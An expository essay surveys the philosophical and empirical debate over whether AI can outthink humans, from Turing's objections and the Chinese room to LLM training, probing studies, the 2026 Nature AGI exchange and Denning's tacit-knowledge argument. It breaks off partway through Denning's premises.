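# Whether AI can outthink humans without human context, culture or sentience

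## What the claim says and what "outthinking" people would mean

The philosophical dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) can outthink people goes back to the first electronic computers. One side holds that human thought depends on things no machine has: a sense of the situation in which people speak and act, membership of a culture, and the capacity to feel. The other side expects machines to exceed people anyway, or points to fields where they already do. In recent years the dispute has centred on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

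### The argument and its age

Critics seldom set their argument out step by step. In premise form it runs:

1. Machines lack context, culture and sentience.
2. Outthinking people requires context, culture and sentience.
3. Therefore machines will not outthink people.

Context here means the unstated facts, intentions and norms that give a statement its meaning. "Nice work", for example, can be praise or an insult depending on the context. Culture covers a community's shared history, values and habits, including its social norms, the mostly unwritten standards of appropriate behaviour. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings or experiences, such as pain or pleasure. The computer scientist Peter Denning appeals to all three in his book *Turing's Mistake*, which its publisher summarises in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (2026). His conclusion, however, is about thought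 that works as human thought does.

The argument has a gap, because a machine that lacks something today may have it in ten years. The conclusion about the future follows only if the lack is permanent, and critics usually add that it is. Context, culture and sentience also each support a separate argument. If someone showed that thinking well requires sentience and that no machine will ever be sentient, that would be enough to prove the claim, even if machines could acquire culture. Replying that LLMs pick up culture from their training text therefore doesn't answer the argument about sentience.

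Most of this was already familiar in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections. The first was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul; Turing replied that this limited God's power to give a soul to whatever He liked. The second was that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. The third was based on Gödel's theorem, by which any sufficiently powerful and consistent system of logic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing answered that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. The fourth was that a machine without feelings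 cannot think. The fifth was that there are things no machine will ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong or enjoy strawberries and cream. The sixth came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything"; Turing replied that machines often surprised him. The seventh was that the nervous system works continuously, while a digital computer moves in jumps. The eighth was that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. The ninth was based on telepathy, for which Turing thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming, and he proposed using a telepathy-proof room for the game.

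The eighth objection is the closest precursor to today's complaint about context. Turing gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. A driver has to decide what to do, and no rulebook could foresee every such case. Turing accepted this but denied that human behaviour therefore follows no laws, since people may obey laws of nature that nobody has yet written down.

### Two meanings of "outthink"

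Much of the disagreement comes from what "outthink" means. It might mean having human-like intelligence, with the same kinds of understanding and experience as a person, but to a higher degree. It could also mean reaching goals or solving problems better than people do, by whatever process.

AI researchers have never settled on one definition of intelligence. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an introduction for general readers, gives two: the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and a group of traits such as reasoning, planning and communicating. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses performance to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific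 American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* includes this wording in its account of how definitions have shifted over decades. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) surveyed such definitions and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

If "intelligence" means human-like intelligence, and thinking as people do includes feeling things and sharing a culture, then a machine without feelings or culture does not think as people do, let alone to a greater degree. The second premise is then close to true by definition, but it supports only the modest conclusion that machines will not be a higher grade of person. It does not show whether people or machines will be better at finding proofs, winning lawsuits or running companies.

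If outthinking people means outperforming them, the same premise becomes a very demanding factual claim, that no process lacking context, culture and feeling can get better results than people get with them. A machine that beats people at a task refutes the claim for that task. AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, did so in 2016 when it beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol by four games to one, and few people would say AlphaGo had a culture or feelings. A critic could make the far more plausible claim that *some* tasks need these things, especially work whose success depends on other people. A negotiator who misses a veiled threat, for example, gets a worse deal even if they are good at arithmetic. But the critic would then have to argue the case for each task, and also show that a machine couldn't get the same result in another way.

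The argument sounds strongest when the meaning of "outthink" changes partway through. A reader accepts that nothing without feelings could think like a person, then concludes that no machine will beat people at science or strategy, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Turing's game rewards a machine for passing as human, but he asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking yet is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection to the game very strong, and answered only that it would not matter for a machine that could play the game well. Success in the game would therefore be evidence that a machine thinks, but failure would show little about whether it does.

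Experiments with the game now support his view. In the study behind UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), judges took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, for the human about 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, about 21% of the time. GPT-4o can write programs and answer exam questions far beyond ELIZA's abilities, but it seemed no more human. Ben Bergen, a coauthor of the study, says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that raw brainpower is no longer the issue. But CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre, describes a *Science* article whose authors complain that the focus on human-like intelligence still shapes talk of AGI and superintelligence.

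AI performance need not rise evenly across fields. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields and below human level in others, in combinations not found in people. They reject the idea that machines advance along a single scale until they reach and then pass human level. If they are right, it usually makes more sense to ask in which fields a machine outthinks people, because a simple yes or no will mislead.

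### Superintelligence and the word "superhuman"

Superintelligence would mean outthinking people in nearly every field. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and general wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people's in virtually all domains. The 1998 definition expressly leaves open whether such an intellect is conscious, so proving that machines feel nothing would not by itself show that superintelligence is impossible. The definition also excludes companies and the scientific community, which outdo any individual at many tasks but are not intellects and do far worse than one human brain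 at some things. For example, Bostrom notes that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's definition is so broad that AlphaGo does not refute the critics. A superintelligence would have to surpass people at persuading, consoling and judging character as well as at Go. If those fields require culture or feeling in a way that no other process can replace, there will be no superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Machines could still far surpass people in mathematics, programming and engineering, and that would change the world a great deal.

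Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she questioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns of losing control to "superhuman" AI. She asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio asked in return whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations.

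Vallor (2024) recounts the exchange in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* and builds her case on it. She argues that "superhuman" means human but more so. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. Nobody calls cheetahs superhuman, although they outrun everyone. Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and Vallor asks what counts as a task. A parent playing with a child is behaving intelligently, but is not looking for the most efficient solution to anything. OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves out whatever has no market price. Vallor fears that people who accept these measures will come to see themselves as slow and faulty machines, as factory owners have long encouraged them to.

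Her objection is about what people are and what they ought to value, and it is compatible with almost any forecast of what machines will do. She accepts that a computer can be superhumanly fast or accurate, and she shares Bengio's worry about powerful, unreliable systems in infrastructure and defence. A reader could accept her whole essay and still expect machines to outperform people wherever there are results to compare. Bengio's reply does not answer her objection, because the possibility that silicon could one day do whatever a brain does is not evidence that present systems do it.

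Performance can be compared only on tasks that have a standard for what counts as better. A referee can say which of two proofs is correct, but nobody can rank two afternoons spent with a child in the same way. Even if a machine surpassed people at everything that can be scored, the comparison would leave out that part of life.

### How developers make a large language model

How an LLM comes by its abilities bears on the first premise, that machines lack context and culture. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, divide the training into three stages, of which the first and largest is prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words; whole words will do here.) The text itself supplies the right answer, because the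 next word is already on the page. The training software then computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction went:

loss = −log p(next word | preceding words)

The upright bar means "given". A network that gave the actual next word a probability of 1 would incur a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Here is the sentence "The soup is cold", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

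| Preceding words | Actual next word | Probability the network gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The soup | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The soup is | cold | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average loss is (4.61 + 0.92 + 1.61) / 3 = 2.38. For each weight in the network, the software calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower that average, then shifts the weight a little in that direction. If the network gives "cold" a probability of 0.5 after many such steps, the loss on that word drops to 0.69 and the average to 2.07. Developers repeat the procedure over enormous collections of text, such as Dolma, an open English collection of three trillion tokens.

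The formula has no term for facts, situations or customs, but learning about any of them can lower the loss. If the passage had opened with a customer sending back her bowl, "cold" should get a higher probability than "hot", and a network that registers such clues predicts better. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn this way. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic. From many sentences like "The professor said that he", a model may learn to associate professors with men, a stereotype that is also part of culture.

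To write, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it might rate "Charles" highest and then, with "Charles" in place, "Darwin". A network with only this training may follow a question with another question, because that is a plausible way for the text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, warn against expecting too much from prediction alone. In the second stage, developers therefore train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss.

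Developers then train the model on rated answers. Usually people mark which of two answers they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A machine can also do the rating. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, then used 66,000 pairs to train a second network to score answers.

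Developers can train a model without ratings on checkable tasks, those whose results a computer can test reliably and easily. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines the aim as maximising the expected value of r(o, a), where o is the model's output, a is the known correct answer and r is the reward that an automatic checker gives. The reward is only a number. In 1950, Turing sketched a way to teach machines by reward and punishment, and noted that his definitions did not presuppose any feelings in the machine.

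DeepSeek used this method to train a model called R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers to each question. The software scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout, not on the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers pooled several attempts at each problem, well above the average human competitor.

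DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero without first having it imitate worked human solutions, because they thought human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language. People preferred this more human-like reasoning, but it slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero began as a network already trained on a large amount of human writing, so its scores don't show how far a machine would get without human culture.

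## Whether a system trained on text can understand meaning

LLMs learn mostly from text, which by itself is only marks in a certain order. A network can learn that "cold" often follows "the soup is" without any contact with soup. Long before chatbots, philosophers asked whether a machine could learn what symbols mean from the patterns they form, and several made well-known arguments that it could not. These arguments bear on whether machines can outthink people only if a machine without understanding would also do worse at some task.

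### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle made the most famous argument that running a program is not enough to understand a language. He imagines a program that answers written questions in Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a Chinese speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with an English version of the program, paper, pencils and filing cabinets. People slide Chinese characters under the door, and he follows the instructions by hand, matching the characters by shape and sliding others back. His answers are excellent, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer running the program does nothing that he hasn't done, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

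Searle later set out the argument in three premises. Programs have only syntax, meaning they handle symbols by their form. Minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things. Syntax is not enough to produce semantics, which the Chinese room is meant to show. He concluded that running a program is never enough to make a mind.

According to the systems reply, Searle is one part of a larger system that includes the instructions, the notes and the cabinets, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Some critics respond that his head would then hold two minds, his own and a Chinese-speaking one that he runs without sharing its thoughts. Searle thought this assumed that the right kind of information processing amounts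 to understanding. But he also makes an assumption, that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing he is running does. Neither side has a way to check, and the argument has changed little in over forty years.

In the robot reply, the program runs in a machine with cameras and limbs, so its symbols are causally linked to the things they stand for. Searle said this would change nothing for the man in the room. Some of the characters he receives might come from a camera, and some he sends out might move an arm, but he would be following the same rules with no more understanding than before.

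Searle's argument doesn't limit what the machine can do, because he grants it perfect behaviour at the start. If a Chinese speaker could write a sound proof or a shrewd contract, so could the room. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is about performance. Searle also held that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would also understand.

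### Definitions that lead only to other definitions

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's puzzle into a question about how symbols get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up each character and finds only more characters to look up. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts with little more information, but they already knew another language.

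Harnad's solution was grounding, which connects some of the symbols directly to the things they stand for. A learner sees horses, picks out the features that distinguish them from other things, and attaches the name to whatever has those features. The learner can then use grounded words to learn new ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify the first zebra they see.

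This does imply a limit on performance. A system with no senses cannot find the zebra in a field, however well it writes about zebras. But engineers have lifted that limit by adding cameras. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a survey chapter, many of the most powerful LLMs now convert images, audio or video into tokens and process them along with text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still holds that LLMs lack grounding and contact with the physical world. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, counts him among the critics who object to LLMs as a route to machine intelligence but not to the goal, since LeCun wants machines that learn through physical experience. A better design could therefore answer his objection.

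### The octopus under the sea

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, because that relation isn't in its data.

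"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can get by with the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

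Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect the lack of meaning to show in behaviour in new situations. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and got useless advice. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they suggested that any model trained purely on language would fail too. That prediction was wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* the same year as their paper, was trained only on text but could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples.

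Asking an LLM for advice about bears is a poor test of understanding, because its training text contains plenty of such advice. A fairer test must use problems unlike those in the training text. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes one in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. GPT-3 had matched or nearly matched people on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with an invented alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols such as % replaced letters. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse.

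Irrelevant details caused similar trouble. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this one.

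Both results fit the octopus story, but both come from older models. Later models handled unfamiliar problems better, at least on some tests. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Mitchell reports that a version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 87.5% of 100 puzzles that ARC's designer had kept unpublished, at nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

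The systems the story was about have also changed. Bender and Koller accepted that a machine might learn meaning if its training data included something besides form. Developers now train models on pictures, and on programs that either run correctly or don't. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that software in an LLM-based product can also treat the model's output as an action, such as a database query, and feed the result back to the model. An octopus with a camera and a way to try things out is in a much better position to learn meaning, and the original argument doesn't cover that case.

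Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the same idea its most popular name in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that such a model stitches together bits of language by how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Lin notes that the phrase stood for a broader critique, which also covered the models' size, the sources of their data and the harm that humanlike text can do. People now use the phrase as a complete theory of what LLMs are. Lin thinks this confuses the aim of training with the abilities of the finished system. We know that a model learned by predicting words, but not what abilities it had to develop to predict them well.

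### Looking inside the network

Researchers can look at what it became, up to a point. As a network processes a text, it turns each token into a list of numbers called activations, which it revises layer by layer. A probe is a small program that tries to read a particular fact from those numbers. To build one, researchers run the network on, say, thousands of statements that they know to be true or false, and record the activations from one layer. They then fit a simple formula that turns the activations into a verdict:

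p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the researchers fit, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would score 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, which σ turns into 0.92, so the probe would classify it as true. A statement with activations (0.2, 1.4) would score −1, which σ turns into 0.27, so the probe would classify it as false. Real models have thousands of activations per token. Researchers test the formula by checking whether it also works on statements they didn't use to fit it.

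The classic experiment comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as an LLM on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Each game was just a list of the squares where the players put their discs. The researchers gave the network no rules and no picture of the board, but only about 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. It did almost as well when they removed a quarter of all possible openings from its training, so it had not simply memorised games. Using probes, they identified from its activations which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights.

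The researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the opposite colour on one square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that position. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network was using the information to predict moves. The result poses a difficulty for Bender and Koller's argument, because a system trained only on the form of the games had recovered the state of the board that the moves were about. Bender and Koller could reply that a list of moves fully determines an Othello board, while no amount of talk determines what a coconut is like.

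Training on text about the real world also leaves traces of that world in a model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of tens of thousands of places to the Llama 2 family of LLMs and fitted probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, the probes explained about 90% of the variation in location. They did worse on regions left out of the fitting, where they tended to position places correctly relative to one another but put the whole group in the wrong spot, so some of the geographic information came from fitting the probes rather than from the model.

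*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) shows how patchy a network's internal map can be. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, and the networks produced directions that were nearly always valid. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those directions implied, it included streets that don't exist and that would have had to pass over other streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from almost 100% to 67%.

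Newer methods trace a model's computation step by step. Keller and Eisenmann describe work from 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, broke a model's activity down into features, patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which then activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also selected possible rhymes for a line of verse before writing the line. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an LLM only ever looks one word ahead, although the method needs much manual work and succeeds on only some prompts.

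Probes can mislead in three ways. The activations may contain information that the network never uses. A powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, which is why Li's team compared their result with one from a random network. And a probe may detect something that only correlates with its target. Keller and Eisenmann report a probe that told true from false statements with 94% accuracy using one layer of Llama-3-8B, a small LLM. They conclude that a model can work out whether a statement is true and still give a wrong answer. They may be right, but the test used clear-cut statements, and a probe could do well on those by detecting which claims people usually make.

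No probe of a network's internals could settle the matter for Searle. If his rulebook required him to keep a sketch of an Othello board in a filing cabinet, he would have an accurate model of the game and still not know what he was playing. The experiments do bear on the octopus argument, because they show that a network can learn facts about a world from sequences alone, though unevenly.

### The argument from behaviour

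In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two UC San Diego colleagues (2026) argue that current LLMs are already generally intelligent. They think we can judge this without examining a model's internal workings, because people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and should judge machines the same way. In their view, no single test is conclusive, but the evidence is cumulative.

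Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, which is enough for Turing's game. The middle tier is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues put the best LLMs in the middle tier and consider that enough for general intelligence, because very few people reach the top tier and nobody calls the rest unintelligent. They also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human way of thinking.

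They reply to the complaint that LLMs have no model of the world by arguing that having one takes only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. They compare LLMs' false statements to people's false memories. They concede that learning from far more text than a child hears is inefficient, but note that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their case to functionalism, the view that being in a mental state is a matter of what the state does. Searle aimed his Chinese room argument at functionalism, so anyone convinced by it will reject their case.

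The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an old objection in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence therefore can't consist in good behaviour. When people infer intelligence from someone's behaviour, they rely on knowing that the other person has a brain like theirs. Shoppers similarly judge fruit at a glance, and would be right to stop if they learned that the shop was full of convincing fakes.

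Maudlin's lookup table argument is correct as a point about definitions, but it is a weaker objection to real machines. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 words, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An LLM therefore isn't looking up a stored reply to every message, so good answers to new questions are evidence of some more general method. Maudlin knows that the table is impossible and says its size is beside the point. He adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can do well without being so large, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent. People would also have to fill in the table, and it could contain only proofs they had already found, so it is no model for a machine that outthinks people.

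Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a later letter in *Nature*. He objects that Chen and colleagues compare people and LLMs by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. He argues that this is enough to explain what LLMs do without mentioning intelligence. On this view, showing that a machine has general intelligence would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

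Knowing how a network learned is different from knowing how it answers a question. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's coauthors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs acquired their abilities, which is why the Dallas experiment was news. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which selects for things as simple as survival and reproduction but led animals to defend territory and form friendships. Vannacci's standard would also be impossible for anyone to meet, because every physical system behaves as its mechanism makes it behave. People would fail the test too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain.

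Another reply in *Nature* focused on reliability. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes how pigeons in the 1960s learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, including pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons reason as people do. It also cites an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm verdicts. In this experiment, the difference in how they reached an answer affected the results in a way that average agreement would hide.

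They are less persuasive on mathematics. They play down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, had not stayed open for that reason. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

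### Whether intelligence needs goals and a body

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that LLMs lack lasting goals of their own. Chen and colleagues admit this but deny that it matters. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately when asked and otherwise doing nothing. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought they dismissed the objection much too quickly. He wrote that it is at least plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change and pursuing them flexibly, in which case an oracle wouldn't have general intelligence.

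Whether that is true depends on how one defines general intelligence. An oracle that only answered questions could still outthink everyone who consulted it. Answering questions would not be enough to run a company for a year, because nobody can write down all the right questions in advance. Developers are working on this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes software called a harness, which repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. The system can then complete a task without a person guiding each step. People still give it the task, so the harness adds persistence more than independent goals.

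Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence requires a body, because people would happily call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner thought Hawking a bad example, since he had a body and a lifetime of experience in it. In Conner's view, the serious version of the objection is that intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings, which a mollusc gets and an oracle may not. Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. He argued that because some of those tasks involve controlling a body, they can't dismiss the body as a human prejudice without changing their definition.

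Feedback seems to matter for performance. A model that can run its program and read the error message can use it to correct itself. In mathematics and programming, though, feedback can come as text, so a model doesn't need a body to receive it.

The post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to Chen and colleagues' question for much the same reason that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence.

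### Meaning as something people do together

Fenoglio argues that both sides of the debate are wrong to look for understanding inside the machine. He starts from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of an expression is its use. People use words to warn, joke, promise and console. Wittgenstein called these shared activities language games, and each has standards for using words correctly. Those standards have to be public. If someone wrote "S" in a diary whenever they had a certain private sensation, nothing could show that they had used "S" wrongly, so it would not be a word.

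Fenoglio also argues that a machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can challenge and correct you. He takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that asserting something means making a commitment. Other speakers keep track of what each person has committed to and whether they were entitled to say it. If an engineer declares a bridge safe, colleagues can demand her reasons and a court can hold her responsible for the claim. An LLM can produce the same sentence, but it makes no commitment by doing so. Whether the sentence counts as a finding or a mistake depends on the people who use it.

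Fenoglio calls this asymmetric communication and says it holds however capable the model is. Some experiments suggest that LLMs can sometimes report on their own internal states, but he replies that these show a causal link between state and report, not a commitment. He intends that no behaviour could meet his criterion, which concerns a speaker's position in a community. Like being married, that position can't be detected by testing someone's abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

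An argument that no behaviour could refute also rules no behaviour out. Meaning could stay on the human side in Fenoglio's sense while machines wrote all the best proofs and won every negotiation. What the argument does offer is a reason to keep people responsible for what they do with a machine's output. He goes too far, I would expect many readers to object, 

in holding that the practical standing of an output depends entirely on how people take it up. Software that adjusts a power grid has its effects whether or not anyone interprets them.

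### Mitchell's case for better tests

Experiments can still test only the part of the dispute that concerns performance, and only if they measure the right thing. Mitchell argues that they often don't at present. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either. She also set out six principles for doing so in *AI Magazine* the same year.

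Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans when the questioner didn't know the answer and when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans failed both tests. He was impressively good at telling from people's faces when to stop tapping, but he wasn't doing arithmetic.

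Mitchell complains that AI researchers seldom run controls like Pfungst's. They usually report how many questions a model got right, though the questions may have been in its training data or it may have found a shortcut that works only on that test. She contrasts this with a 17-year dispute in which psychologists challenged one another's explanations of why babies seemed to prefer helpful characters. In 2007, infants who had watched a puppet show reached for the puppet that had helped another up a hill. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced happily at the top only in the helpful scenes, and found that babies chose whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The first team disputed this, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no preference for helpers.

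Others want new measures too. In a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that the lack of a clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI encourages subjective claims. They propose comparing systems with people across a range of cognitive abilities. The *Science* article that CHIA announced proposes dropping the question of whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a person.

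Mitchell's group gave o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people ConceptARC, a simpler set of coloured-grid puzzles, each built around one basic idea such as inside and outside. They asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea. Neither people nor models necessarily state the rule they actually used, so the gap is only a clue to how the models solved the puzzles. But a solver using the wrong rule will keep getting the grids right until a puzzle has a different answer under that rule than under the intended one.

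## Knowledge that people do not write down

People often cannot fully put into words how they solve a puzzle, ride a bicycle, judge whether dough has risen enough or sense that a meeting is going badly. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. Denning (2027) argues in *Turing's Mistake* that computers can never have it, and that human-level AI is therefore an illusion.

### Denning's argument

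Peter Denning is best known for his work on virtual memory, which lets programs use more memory than a computer physically has. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, sets out his reasoning, which comes down to this:

1. A computer can process only data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can recognise.
2. Nobody can encode tacit knowledge in such a form.
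3. Therefore computers cannot have tacit knowledge.

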